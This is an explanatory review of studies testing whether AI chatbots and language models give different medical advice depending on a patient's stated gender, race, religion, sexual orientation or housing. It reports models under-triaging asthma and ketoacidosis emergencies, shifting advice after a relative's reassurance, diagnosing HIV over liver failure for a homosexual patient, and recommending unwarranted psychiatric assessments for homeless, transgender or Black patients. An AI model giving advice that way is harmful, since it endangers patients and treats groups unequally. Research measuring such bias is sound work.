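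The prompts for white users didn't mention race, which is probably how many white users write. As a result, the experiment can't separate the effect of the word "Black" from the effect of stating any race. Every prompt stated a gender, so the test also had no gender-neutral version.

The main measure was *under-triage*, which means advising less urgent care than the case requires. Fourteen vignettes had a single correct level, either C or D, and these produced 224 answers, half for men and half for women. For vignettes with two acceptable levels, the team counted how often ChatGPT Health's advice differed from its advice in the plainest version. The raw odds ratios in the table are calculated directly from the counts, while the adjusted ones come from the team's statistical model.

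| Comparison | Outcome | Counts | Raw odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women against men | Under-triage | 19/112 against 16/112 | 1.23 | 1.96 (0.51 to 7.53) |
| Black against no stated race | Under-triage | 19/112 against 16/112 | 1.23 | 1.96 (0.51 to 7.53) |
| Women against men | Shift in advice | 22/240 against 18/240 | 1.24 | 1.38 (0.63 to 3.06) |
| Black against no stated race | Shift in advice | 17/240 against 23/240 | 0.72 | 0.61 (0.27 to 1.36) |
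| Reassurance against none | Shift in advice | 32/240 against 8/240 | 4.46 | 11.69 (3.74 to 36.57) |

The counts for gender and race are the same by coincidence, which the team confirmed by checking the individual answers.

### Why the test found no effect but can't rule one out

Under-triage, or advice to seek care less urgently than needed, occurred in 17.0% of answers for women and 14.3% of answers for men, a difference of three answers. If gender had no effect, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about a third of the time. The team found no significant effect of gender or race.

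But the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.51 to 7.53. If ChatGPT Health understated the urgency of a case for men 20% of the time, the corresponding range for women would be 11% to 65%. The data are compatible with equal treatment, a moderate advantage for women or a very large disadvantage.

The interval is so wide because the outcome hardly varied within each scenario. Only 35 of ChatGPT Health's 224 answers were under-triage, and 28 of those were among the 32 answers to a single asthma scenario. In most of the other scenarios, it almost never made this error. When nearly all the answers to a scenario are wrong, or nearly all are right, the results for men and women can't differ much. In their published reply to the journal's reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that the result for race reflected "sparse events rather than demonstrated equity", a limitation that also applies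 to the result for gender.

The adjusted odds ratio of 1.96 is well above the raw 1.23 because it estimates how much gender changes the odds of under-triage within a case, using a model in which each case has its own underlying risk. The raw ratio compares women with men across all answers combined. Combining cases with very different risks pulls that ratio towards 1, even when men and women have exactly the same cases.

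For example, suppose that being a woman doubles the odds of under-triage in every case, and that ChatGPT Health under-triages men 80% of the time in one difficult case and 1% of the time in each of five easy cases. In the difficult case, the odds are 4 to 1 for men and therefore 8 to 1 for women, which means women are under-triaged 89% of the time. In the easy cases, women are under-triaged about 2% of the time. Averaged over all six cases, the rates are 14.2% for men and 16.5% for women. The odds ratio calculated from these averages is 1.19, although it is 2 within each case.

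The real data are similar, with one difficult scenario and many easy ones. The adjusted ratio is the right one for estimating what would happen if a particular patient changed only her stated gender, but it depends on the few scenarios in which answers varied. The figure of 1.96 is not evidence that ChatGPT Health nearly doubles a woman's risk.

### The effect of a reassuring relative

The test detected one social influence. When the prompt added that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the share of shifted recommendations rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. The adjusted odds ratio was 11.7, and the lower end of its interval was 3.74, well above 1. The test would probably also have detected an effect of gender or race on the same vignettes if it had been nearly as large.

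The effect appeared only in the vignettes for which the physicians accepted two levels of urgency, and in those vignettes just 3 of 480 answers fell below the lowest acceptable level. Of the 40 shifts with or without reassurance, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care, so the comment seems to have reduced the stability of the advice more than its caution. In the clear urgent cases, under-triage was slightly lower with the comment than without it (13.4% against 17.9%), but chance could explain the difference.

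### Two scenarios behind the headline

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of the cases that physicians judged to be emergencies (33 of 64 answers, or 51.6%). This finding attracted the most attention, but it did not concern identity.

A journal reviewer pointed out that all 64 answers came from two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood of people with diabetes. By then the team had also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room in all 128 of those answers, whatever the user's gender or race. Combining them with the original 64 lowers the under-triage rate to 17%.

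The reviewer also objected to treating the 960 answers as 960 separate tests, since changing the details barely changed the output. This matters for identity too, because ChatGPT Health seems to give the right advice to a user with obvious stroke symptoms regardless of gender or race. A stated identity could change the decision in an uncertain case, but the test had very few urgent cases of that kind.

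In the asthma scenario, a 36-year-old had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health usually recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. In the published explanations for a white man, a white woman and a Black woman, it gave nearly the same reason, that the patient could still speak in full sentences. These are selected examples, but they suggest that a shared medical error caused most of the under-triage.

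### Whether the answer format caused the failures

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argued in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that much of the under-triage occurred because the chatbot was forced to answer by choosing a letter. They could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested five other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Their strongest evidence comes from an asthma case of their own. They gave it to each model 25 times asking for one of the four letters and 25 times asking for a free-text answer. When answering by letter, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Google's Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three recommended it every time in free text. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats.

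They also wrote 17 scenarios in the style of patients' messages. Accuracy on these rose from 63.6% with the exam-style instructions to 70.1% without them. AI models helped write the scenarios and judged the free-text answers, so the improvement depends partly on how the judging models scored those answers.

The result is less clear with the Mount Sinai prompts themselves. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested one version each of the asthma and ketoacidosis scenarios, both with a white woman who had been reassured and faced a barrier to care. With the original wording, 6 of 10 answers recommended emergency care. After they removed the exam-style instructions but kept the patient's question, the two AI judges agreed that 4 of 20 answers did. The numbers are small, but the forced choice can't explain the failures here, because emergency advice became rarer without it.

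They then gave two of the models all 16 versions of both scenarios. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, so neither gender nor race affected its advice. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in 13 of 16 answers when the scenario had no reassuring comment and in 3 of 16 when it had one. A relative's reassurance seems to have led Claude, unlike ChatGPT Health, to under-triage real emergencies. The published results don't separate Claude's answers by gender or race.

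Given this dispute, the Mount Sinai result on identity applies only to one product and one way of asking. A forced choice could hide an effect of gender by pushing nearly all answers to the same letter, as may have happened with asthma. It could also exaggerate an effect when two letters are nearly tied. Nobody has repeated the gender and race comparison on ChatGPT Health with free-text answers.

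### Tests against a symptom checker and against physicians

An earlier experiment did use free text and prompts written from the patient's point of view. In *Mixed methods assessment of the influence of demographics on medical advice*, Andreadis, Newman and colleagues (2024) presented 27 common complaints to GPT-4 in the summer of 2023. They varied age, sex and race or ethnicity to make 540 prompts, and ran each one three times. They compared the diagnoses with those from WebMD's Symptom Checker, a website that suggests possible causes for a list of symptoms.

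ChatGPT matched WebMD in 91% of diagnoses, although the two agreed on the most likely diagnosis only 24% of the time. Neither its diagnostic accuracy nor its urgent-care recommendations differed significantly by sex or race. If the 1,620 answers were split evenly by sex, a gap of about 5 percentage points in urgent-care advice would normally have been statistically significant. A large average difference is therefore unlikely for these complaints, though averaging could obscure a difference in any one of them.

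ChatGPT recommended urgent care significantly more often to 75-year-olds than to 25-year-olds. Much of this difference is probably warranted, since serious illness is more common in old age. The difference also shows that the experiment could detect a demographic effect.

WebMD is a weak standard for good advice because it can be wrong too. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used physicians' judgments instead. Its benchmark has 6,232 scenarios from patients' posts, cancer cases and examination questions. Ten physicians judged 2,454 of these, with three independent opinions on each. The majority opinion on the original wording counted as the correct answer.

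The physicians and five models answered the 2025 study's three questions, about self-care, clinic visits and tests. No physician saw two versions of the same case, so none could notice that only the gender had changed. The table gives accuracy on whether the patient should see a clinician.

| | Original text | Gender swapped | Gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 94.0% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
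| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 89.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.7% | 79.1% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.5% | 87.1% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 82.8% | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 70.1% | 69.8% | 65.9% |

The physicians' accuracy fell by just over 2 points when the gender changed. Part of that drop may be artificial, because each physician's opinion on the original text had helped to decide the correct answer. GPT-4o started out more accurate than the physicians but lost about 7 points, and DeepSeek's model lost 23. The change therefore affected most of these models more than it affected the physicians.

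For most models, removing the gender worsened the results about as much as swapping it. This fits the 2025 finding that these models are sensitive to edits in general, and is hard to explain by a preference for men or women. However, the newer benchmark does not test typos or capitals for comparison.

The researchers also checked whether the models did worse on cases that had originally described a woman. Most of the gaps were not significant. The exception was Google's medical model MedGemma, which was less accurate about clinic visits for these cases both before and after the genders were swapped. If the stated gender had caused the gap, the disadvantage should have moved to the other cases after the swap. It did not, so the likelier cause is something else in the cases that originally described women, such as the complaints or the way the patients wrote. The same could be true of the worse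 advice for women in the 2025 study.

The models' most common error in this benchmark was recommending care that the physicians thought unnecessary. All five models are older or smaller than the leading chatbots of late 2026, so the drops may differ in size for the chatbots people use now.

### Pain treatment and diagnosis in Chinese models

Gender bias can also affect what happens once a patient seeks care. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the Chinese models Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. The researchers varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance in eight cases and asked the models to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with statements about what the patient needed.

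The models gave pain treatment higher agreement ratings for men than for women. In one case the averages were 4.25 for men and 4.12 for women, and in another 3.24 and 3.07. Both differences remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but they were small, roughly a quarter and a fifth of the usual spread in the ratings. With about 1,200 ratings for each sex on every statement, even a slight difference can be significant.

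The ratings also don't show whether a patient would be prescribed the treatment. An average of 4.12 still means agreement with the treatment, so the first gap might change nothing for a real patient. The second gap is nearer the middle of the scale, where a small shift could more easily change agreement to disagreement. Either way, the difference is unwarranted because the rest of the case was identical.

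In a second experiment, the same team asked for diagnoses and treatment plans in 19 cases, with 25 runs of each version. This experiment focused on sex, ethnicity and social class, while the larger emergency-department experiments also label patients as gay, transgender or homeless. Changing the patient's sex significantly changed the position of the main diagnosis in 8 of the 19 cases, but did not consistently favour men or women.

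One of those cases shows how such a change could affect urgency. The patient had come to an emergency department, and the experts' preferred diagnosis was acid reflux. The models ranked reflux higher for women, at an average position of 3.2 compared with 4.0 for men. They ranked a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lungs, lower for women, at 6.4 compared with 5.7. The women's lists were therefore better in this case, but if the patient did have a clot, the same tendency would make the models rank it lower for a woman than for a man.

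Liu and colleagues found no significant variation by any patient characteristic in how often the models recommended advanced imaging. However, the models recommended referral to another facility 1.1 percentage points more often for ethnic minorities than for Han Chinese patients. The researchers interpret this as a possible sign of refusing to treat minority patients, but the difference was not consistent from case to case.

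### Whether everyone can read the advice

Two users can receive the same recommendation and still be unequally served if one can't understand it. In *Dr. Bias*, Kondrup and Imouza (2025) compared the language of 42,000 answers from the smaller Llama 3 model. They combined four age groups, three sexes (female, male and intersex) and seven US ethnic categories into 84 patient profiles, and collected answers to 500 medical questions for each.

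They measured readability with two standard formulas based on sentence and word length. Higher scores on the Flesch reading-ease scale mean easier text, and plain English usually scores 60 or more. The Flesch–Kincaid formula uses the same features to estimate the years of US schooling needed to understand the text.

| Profile | Reading ease | School grade |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 5.9 | 22.5 |
| Female | 4.8 | 22.7 |
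| Intersex | −3.5 | 24.6 |

The difference between answers for men and women was too small for a reader to notice. Answers for intersex profiles were longer and harder to read. By ethnicity, American Indian and Alaska Native profiles received the least readable text in every medical category, with Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander profiles close behind. White and Asian profiles received the most readable text. The differences grew when the researchers combined sex and ethnicity.

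The readability scores are questionable. A school grade of 22 is beyond a doctorate, and the two formulas together imply sentences of about 40 words. Chatbots rarely write sentences that long, but they often write lists without full stops, which software can mistake for one long sentence. Some of the gap between groups may therefore reflect how often the model used lists. Answers that repeat a long label such as "American Indian or Alaska Native" would also score as harder, although answers for "White or European American", another long label, scored among the easiest.

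The model also generated a new set of 500 questions for each profile, without knowing who the patient was. Profiles therefore can't be compared question by question, and the experiment relies on the large number of answers to even out differences between the sets. That probably works for the broad comparisons.

Kondrup and Imouza found almost no difference in urgency. The largest gap between two ethnic groups in their measure of medical emergency was 0.0041, or about four answers in a thousand if the measure is a share of answers. Andreadis and colleagues tested the larger GPT-4 and found no significant demographic difference in readability, but its answers were also written at a college level. A user of any gender or race who reads below that level could miss the advice on when to go to hospital.

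## Religion: changes in diagnosis, accuracy and confidence

Researchers have tested religion far less than gender or race. None of the urgency experiments described so far varied it, and new work still leaves it out. For example, *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) labelled the patients in 150 exam questions as male or female and as white, Black or Hispanic, but gave none of them a religion.

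In the largest experiment on religion, mentioning it made most models slightly less accurate. But mentioning that a patient was heterosexual had about the same effect, so the errors may have little to do with religion.

### Adding one sentence to 2,364 exam questions

For *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) took 2,364 questions about adult patients from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing exam questions. They excluded questions that already mentioned religion or sexual orientation, and analysed psychiatric ones separately. They added "The patient is Catholic", "The patient is Muslim" or "The patient is atheist" just before the final sentence of each question. Other versions described the patient as heterosexual or homosexual, or gave both a sexual orientation and a religion. Nine models then chose one of four answers.

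The table gives each model's accuracy on the original questions and the change, in percentage points, after each label.

| Model | Original | Catholic | Muslim | Atheist | Heterosexual | Homosexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.58% | +1.15 | +0.09 | +0.60 | +0.72 | −0.33 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.77% | +0.51 | −1.06 | −0.51 | −1.52 | −3.39 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 64.21% | −1.10 | −2.41 | −0.72 | −1.60 | −2.37 |
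| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.57% | −1.52 | −1.31 | −0.12 | −1.65 | −2.62 |
| Qwen3-30B | 73.39% | −0.97 | −1.60 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.31% | −0.77 | −1.48 | −1.10 | −1.74 | −2.92 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.44% | −1.86 | −2.06 | −2.19 | −2.65 | −7.21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.43% | −1.53 | −1.15 | −0.55 | −1.40 | −3.05 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.21% | −0.84 | −0.63 | −0.67 | −0.80 | −1.35 |

Each religious label caused GPT-5.1, the most accurate model, to answer a net 15 to 20 more of the 2,364 questions incorrectly. The label "heterosexual" had a similar effect, adding 19 wrong answers, which suggests that GPT-5.1 has no particular problem with religion.

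Some of the other models lost more accuracy. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a small medical model, lost 2.41 points when the patient was described as Muslim, and the larger OpenBioLLM-70B lost about 2 points with each of the three religious labels. But the smallest model became slightly more accurate with all three.

Averaged over the nine models, accuracy fell by 0.8 points for Catholics, 1.3 for Muslims and 0.6 for atheists. "Muslim" lowered accuracy more than "Catholic" in six of the nine models, but this is weak evidence that models treat Muslims worse, since nine coin tosses would produce at least six heads a quarter of the time. The evidence of a difference between "homosexual" and "heterosexual" is much stronger. "Homosexual" lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on average, compared with 1.2 for "heterosexual", and lowered it more in every model.

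Chance also affects these figures. Testoni and Calixto asked each question ten times, shuffling the options each time, and calculated accuracy from one of the ten answers, picked at random. They did not run a second batch of the original questions to measure how much accuracy varies by chance. They report only occasional significant falls in accuracy for Catholic and Muslim patients. With three religious labels and nine models, one or two of the 27 comparisons would look significant by chance alone.

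### Religious bias or distraction

Almost any edit can change a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA cases, and 14.9% of the answers changed. When they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, 14.1% changed.

They then reanalysed an earlier set of medical cases in which other researchers had altered the patient's gender or writing style. These changes had a significantly larger effect than rewording in only 5 of 120 tests, about as many as chance alone would produce. The same method did detect gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

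An added sentence lowers accuracy far more if it hints at a wrong answer. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added to a drunk patient's case that a friend of the patient's aunt carries candy for low blood sugar. GPT-4o then diagnosed the patient with low blood sugar. Sentences like this lowered accuracy by up to 17.9 points. Closed models from OpenAI and other companies lost less than 4 points on average, while general-purpose open models lost about 11. Telling models to ignore irrelevant information did not significantly help.

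For *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) wrote each distracting sentence to suggest a particular wrong option, then selected the most misleading ones. Nine open models lost 19–32 points of accuracy and chose the suggested option 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as before.

A stereotype could work the same way. If a model associates gay men with HIV, the word "homosexual" hints at HIV much as the candy hints at low blood sugar. "Catholic" suggests no common diagnosis, so it should do little more harm than any other extra sentence. This would explain why the religious labels had about the same effect as "heterosexual" while "homosexual" had a larger one. Testoni and Calixto's totals can't confirm this explanation because they count the wrong answers without showing which ones the models chose.

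"Heterosexual" is also an imperfect control. Exam writers usually include a detail for a reason, so a model may treat any mention of sexual orientation as a clue. *Instability Floors* (2026) describes three better controls for tests of race: running the same prompt again, putting a true but medically irrelevant personal detail in the same place, and using an invented nationality to show the effect of a rare word. A similar test of religion could compare "The patient is Muslim" with "The patient is a chess player".

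The label's position also affects the size of the loss. When Testoni and Calixto moved "homosexual" from its own sentence to the opening description of the patient, OpenBioLLM-70B's loss shrank from 7.21 points to 3.50 and Llama-3.1-70B's from 2.92 to 1.36. Both losses were still larger than the same models' losses with "heterosexual" in that position.

### Religion combined with sexual orientation

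Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B lost 5.58 points when the patient was both homosexual and Catholic, compared with 2.37 for "homosexual" alone and 1.10 for "Catholic" alone. Testoni and Calixto conclude that combined identities often do more harm than the two effects added together.

Their figures support this for some models but not in general. Across nine models and three religious labels, the combined fall was larger than the sum of the separate falls in only 8 of 27 cases. OpenBioLLM-70B lost 7.21 points for a homosexual patient but 2.65 for a homosexual Muslim patient. On average, the models lost 3.0 points when the homosexual patient was Catholic, 2.4 when Muslim and 2.8 when atheist, all close to the 2.7 for "homosexual" alone.

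In five models, Testoni and Calixto also combined each religious label with "heterosexual". Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.4 points, generally less than with "homosexual". Replacing "homosexual" with "gay" gave similar results, so the slightly dated term doesn't explain the effect.

The pattern did not appear in a separate, smaller set of 423 questions about psychiatry and substance use, where the four models tested lost about as much accuracy for heterosexual patients as for homosexual ones. This is surprising, because stereotypes about mental illness and drug use could easily have influenced the answers, but a modest difference is harder to detect with fewer questions.

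### How sure the models were

A hospital could let a model answer when it is confident and pass uncertain cases to a doctor. This is safe only if the model has good *calibration*, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

Testoni and Calixto measured confidence by how much a model's ten answers to the same question agreed. Their method, *semantic entropy*, counts answers with the same meaning as one answer. In a multiple-choice test, that simply means answers that pick the same option. If p is the share of answers that pick each option, then

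H(p) = −Σ p log p

c = 1 − H(p)/log 4

H(p) measures disagreement, and its maximum with four options is log 4. The confidence c is therefore 1 when all ten answers agree and 0 when they are spread evenly over the four options. If seven answers pick one option and three pick another, H(p) = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3) ≈ 0.611. Since log 4 ≈ 1.386, c ≈ 0.56.

The *Brier score* compares this confidence with whether the model's most common answer was right. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between c and 1 if that answer was right, or between c and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

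| Split of ten answers | Confidence c | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 5 to 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A confident mistake gets the largest penalty, which is appropriate for medical use. If the hospital calls a doctor only when c is below 0.7, the doctor will see the 7-to-3 case, but nobody will check a case in which the model gave the same wrong answer ten times.

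Stating a patient's religion did not worsen GPT-5.1's Brier score, which was 0.07 on the original questions. The score fell by 6.3% for Catholic patients, 1.5% for Muslims and 0.3% for atheists, but rose by 6.0% for homosexual patients. Llama-3.1-70B's score rose by 7.4% for Catholics, 10.9% for Muslims, 13.6% for heterosexuals and 29.3% for homosexuals. These percentages look large partly because the original scores were so low; the 29.3% rise was only about 0.02.

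The Brier score also gets worse when a model makes more mistakes. Testoni and Calixto therefore also report the *expected calibration error*, which groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. GPT-5.1's calibration error was 5.53 points on the original questions, 5.30 for Muslim patients and 5.54 for homosexual patients. By this measure, GPT-5.1 did not have the "calibration crisis" they describe. Llama-3.1-70B's calibration error did increase, from 4.88 points to 5.61 for Muslim patients and 6.73 for homosexual patients.

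A model can make more mistakes without becoming much less confident. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 1.53 points for Catholic patients while its average confidence rose by 0.20, and for homosexual patients its accuracy fell by 3.05 points while its confidence fell by only 0.13. A hospital that used confidence to choose which cases a doctor should review would have had almost no sign of these extra mistakes. OpenBioLLM-70B's confidence, by contrast, fell by 4.41 points for Muslims and 2.41 for Catholics, so the hospital would probably send more of its Muslim patients' cases to a doctor. The extra reviews could catch errors but could also make those patients wait longer.

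These measures matter mainly for clinical software, because someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain normally sees only one answer and isn't shown how often ten answers would have agreed.

### A liver problem mistaken for HIV

Testoni and Calixto also removed the answer options and had three models answer in their own words. In one case, staff at a homeless shelter had found a 67-year-old man barely conscious and smelling of alcohol. He had a history of injecting drugs and of hepatitis C, his skin was yellow, and his abdomen was swollen with fluid. The models had to identify the cause of his kidney problems, which was liver failure.

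GPT-5.1 correctly attributed the patient's kidney failure to his damaged liver when the case described him as heterosexual, but to a kidney disease caused by HIV when the case described him as homosexual. Its confidence stayed high even when it was wrong.

HIV is more common among men who have sex with men, so the label could reasonably make a doctor think of an HIV test. But both versions also mentioned injecting drugs, which raises the risk of HIV too. The yellow skin and swollen abdomen were strong evidence of liver disease, and a small change in the starting odds of HIV should not have outweighed them. A doctor who followed the mistaken answer might concentrate on HIV while the liver failure got worse.

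The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. Across all the free-text questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 69.25% by 3.81 points for homosexual patients and by 0.64 points for heterosexual ones. The drop for homosexual patients was nearly three times as large as in the multiple-choice test, perhaps because a model answering in free text can give a stereotyped answer that would not have been among the four options. Another AI model, GPT-5-mini, marked the answers, and a clinician who checked 82 of them agreed with it 89% of the time. The researchers did not test religion in free text.

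### A religious label compared with a religious setting

*Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri, 2026) compared three ways of mentioning a patient's religion in 150 MedQA questions. One version gave a label, such as "a 31-year-old Muslim man from a Middle Eastern city". Another gave a situation, such as symptoms that began during evening prayer at a mosque, and a third gave both. A clinician confirmed that none of these details changed the correct answer.

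Unlike Testoni and Calixto's experiment, this one had a neutral control, a sentence stating that the patient had arrived with a family member and shown ID at registration. The table gives accuracy for the Muslim patients when the models answered only with a letter.

| Model | Original | Neutral sentence | Label | Situation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.67% | 90.67% | 90.00% | 90.67% | 85.33% |
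| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.67% | 94.00% | 94.67% | 94.00% | 86.67% |
| MedGemma-27B | 72.00% | 72.67% | 70.00% | 70.00% | 69.33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.67% | 60.67% | 62.00% | 60.67% | 58.00% |
| MedGemma-4B | 54.00% | 52.67% | 52.00% | 54.00% | 50.67% |

For most models, accuracy was about the same with the label alone or the situation alone as with the neutral sentence. GPT-5.2 got 136 questions right with the neutral sentence, 135 with the label and 136 with the situation, but only 128 with both. DeepSeek-R1 got 141 right with the neutral sentence and 130 with both.

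The combined version changed more of the text than the neutral sentence did, so the results don't establish that the models ignore one religious detail but not two. A fairer control would have added two neutral details. Accuracy also fell by similar amounts when the patient was Indigenous Canadian or Southeast Asian. GPT-5.2 scored 87.33% and 86.67% on those combined versions, so the effect doesn't seem specific to Muslims. The label for Muslim patients also states a region, so the effects of religion and region can't be separated.

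The p-values also need caution, because the researchers report values below 10⁻¹⁴ for every model, and many of the accuracies are too close together to produce values that small. For example, MedGemma-27B got 108 of the original questions right and 102, 105 and 106 of the versions labelled with the three groups. No arrangement of those answers could give a p-value below about 0.008.

The written explanations are better evidence of stereotyping. In a second run, the models had to explain their answers in two or three sentences, and GPT-5.2 then flagged explanations that relied on the patient's culture. In the combined versions, it flagged 43 of its own 441 explanations, and 24 of those (56%) led to a wrong answer. Judging by the published accuracies, only about 7% of its other explanations did.

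When the researchers read flagged cases themselves, they found unsupported claims that a disease was more common in the patient's group, or assumptions about a diet the question never mentioned. The reasoning sometimes relied on these assumptions instead of more important symptoms. But cultural reasoning may be more common when a model can't work out the answer, so the 56% doesn't show that it caused all of those errors.

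### Users' own words and other religions

The exam questions describe patients in a doctor's language. Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use in *CCBENCH* by taking 52 real questions from online health forums. They invented 60 users from six cultures, including Afghan and Nepali ones, and gave each a history of simulated chats with remarks such as "I eat halal food". They checked whether the models adapted their health advice to each user's customs.

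GPT-5.2 did so only 6.5% of the time, and 22.2% of the time when the prompt stated the customs outright. A chatbot that overlooks a halal diet could recommend a medicine made from pigs without telling the user that it is. But the test scored how well the advice fitted the user's culture, not whether it was medically correct. The AI judge also agreed with human annotators only 62–64% of the time.

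Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested ten older models for associations with Buddhism, Islam and Judaism. The models wrote short profiles of two people from different groups, then had to match one to a positive description and the other to a negative one. The average bias score for religion was 0.40, equivalent to making the stereotyped choice about 70% of the time, and was the highest of the six categories tested. Because the models had to assign both descriptions, the score shows which way they lean when forced to choose, not how often they would judge a patient by religion unprompted.

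Jia and colleagues also found that some models treated requests for religious accommodations, such as a special diet, as a "complication" and kept to the standard plan. The patient's values justified a change, so this error is the opposite of letting religion distort a diagnosis.

Neither accuracy experiment was designed to test Hindu, Jewish, Sikh or Buddhist patients. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) includes a Hindu user considering converting to Sikhism, but it concerns religious guidance, not medicine. Testoni and Calixto did not report results for religion combined with gender, so their experiment can't show whether Muslim women and Muslim men get different answers.

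The accuracy experiments also did not measure how urgently the models would tell someone to seek care. In one of Testoni and Calixto's questions, a 75-year-old Catholic woman has been short of breath for six months, and the model has to identify the change in her heart muscle. A model could get that wrong and still correctly tell her to see a doctor.

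## Sexual orientation, gender identity, housing and income: tests, treatment and psychiatric referral

Deciding whether to order a scan, admit a patient or arrange a psychiatric assessment often takes judgement, whereas an exam question has one correct answer. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York have run the largest experiments on how a stated identity affects AI models' advice on such decisions. They labelled patients by sexual orientation, gender identity, housing and income as well as race. The labels had little effect on the models' urgency ratings, but some had a very large effect on psychiatric referral.

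### The emergency-department experiments

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) released their first results in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, a preprint (a paper shared before journal review). They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 vignettes of emergency patients, each with an age, a complaint, a history, examination findings and vital signs. Two physicians checked 200 of the vignettes and revised fewer than 5% of those.

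The team made 24 versions of each vignette, one with no identity and 23 with labels such as "bisexual", "transgender woman", "Black", "low-income" or "unhoused" (homeless). Nine models, including GPT-4o and open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families, then answered four multiple-choice questions about every version:

- Triage: urgent or non-urgent
- Further tests: none, basic tests such as blood work, basic imaging such as an X-ray, or advanced imaging such as a CT or MRI scan
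- Treatment: outpatient care, observation, a hospital ward or intensive care
- Mental health assessment: indicated or not indicated

The preprint covered 432,000 answers. The final study, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, was larger. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, nine models gave more than 1.7 million recommendations on 1,000 cases, each tested with 32 patient backgrounds. AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that half of the cases were real and half synthetic. Because the cases and labels differ, figures from the preprint can't be cited as results of the published study.

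### Small changes in urgency, large changes in psychiatric referral

The preprint scores each model on each question by the average gap in answers for labelled and unlabelled patients, as a percentage of the answer scale. The table shows the models with the smallest and largest gaps.

| Question | Smallest average gap | Largest average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 0.7% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 2.3% (GPT-4o) |
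| Further tests | 0.3% (Gemma-2-9B) | 1.2% (Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2-72B) |
| Treatment | 1.0% (Gemma-2-27B) | 2.4% (Phi-3.5-mini) |
| Mental health assessment | 2.2% (Gemma-2-9B) | 25.0% (Qwen-2-72B) |

These scores ignore the direction of each gap, so random variation alone would push them above zero. The team ran each version only once, so it could not measure that variation. Chance could account for much of a 1% or 2% gap, but not for a 25% gap.

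Across all nine models, the triage score rose by 0.015 to 0.018 for Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients, which means fewer than two extra patients in every hundred were rated urgent. The score for mental health assessment rose by up to 0.322, or about 32 extra patients in every hundred.

The largest effect was in GPT-4o's recommendations for homeless patients. Omar and colleagues report that the model was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for them than for unlabelled patients. They also report a difference of 0.840 in the average score, which is a rise of 84 percentage points if "no" and "yes" are one point apart.

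The two figures agree if "no" counted as 1 and "yes" as 2. The average score would then have risen by 73%, from about 1.15 to 1.99. The share of patients sent for assessment would have risen from about 15% to 99%, a much larger change than "73% more likely" suggests. But the preprint's figures for transgender men don't fit this reading. A 40.6% increase and a difference of 0.584 imply a starting score of 1.44, rather than about 1.15, for the same model and the same unlabelled patients. At least one of the figures seems to be wrong, although both sets describe large effects.

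In some cases, adding a label to the patient's description led models to recommend a mental health assessment that the symptoms did not call for. One patient was a 45-year-old with lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended an assessment if the patient was gay, bisexual, non-binary or transgender, but not if the patient was unlabelled. Another patient was a 70-year-old with high blood pressure and severe chest pain spreading to the back, a classic warning sign of a tear in the main artery from the heart. The labels "Black" and "unhoused" had the same effect in this case. Two physicians found no reason for a mental health assessment in either case.

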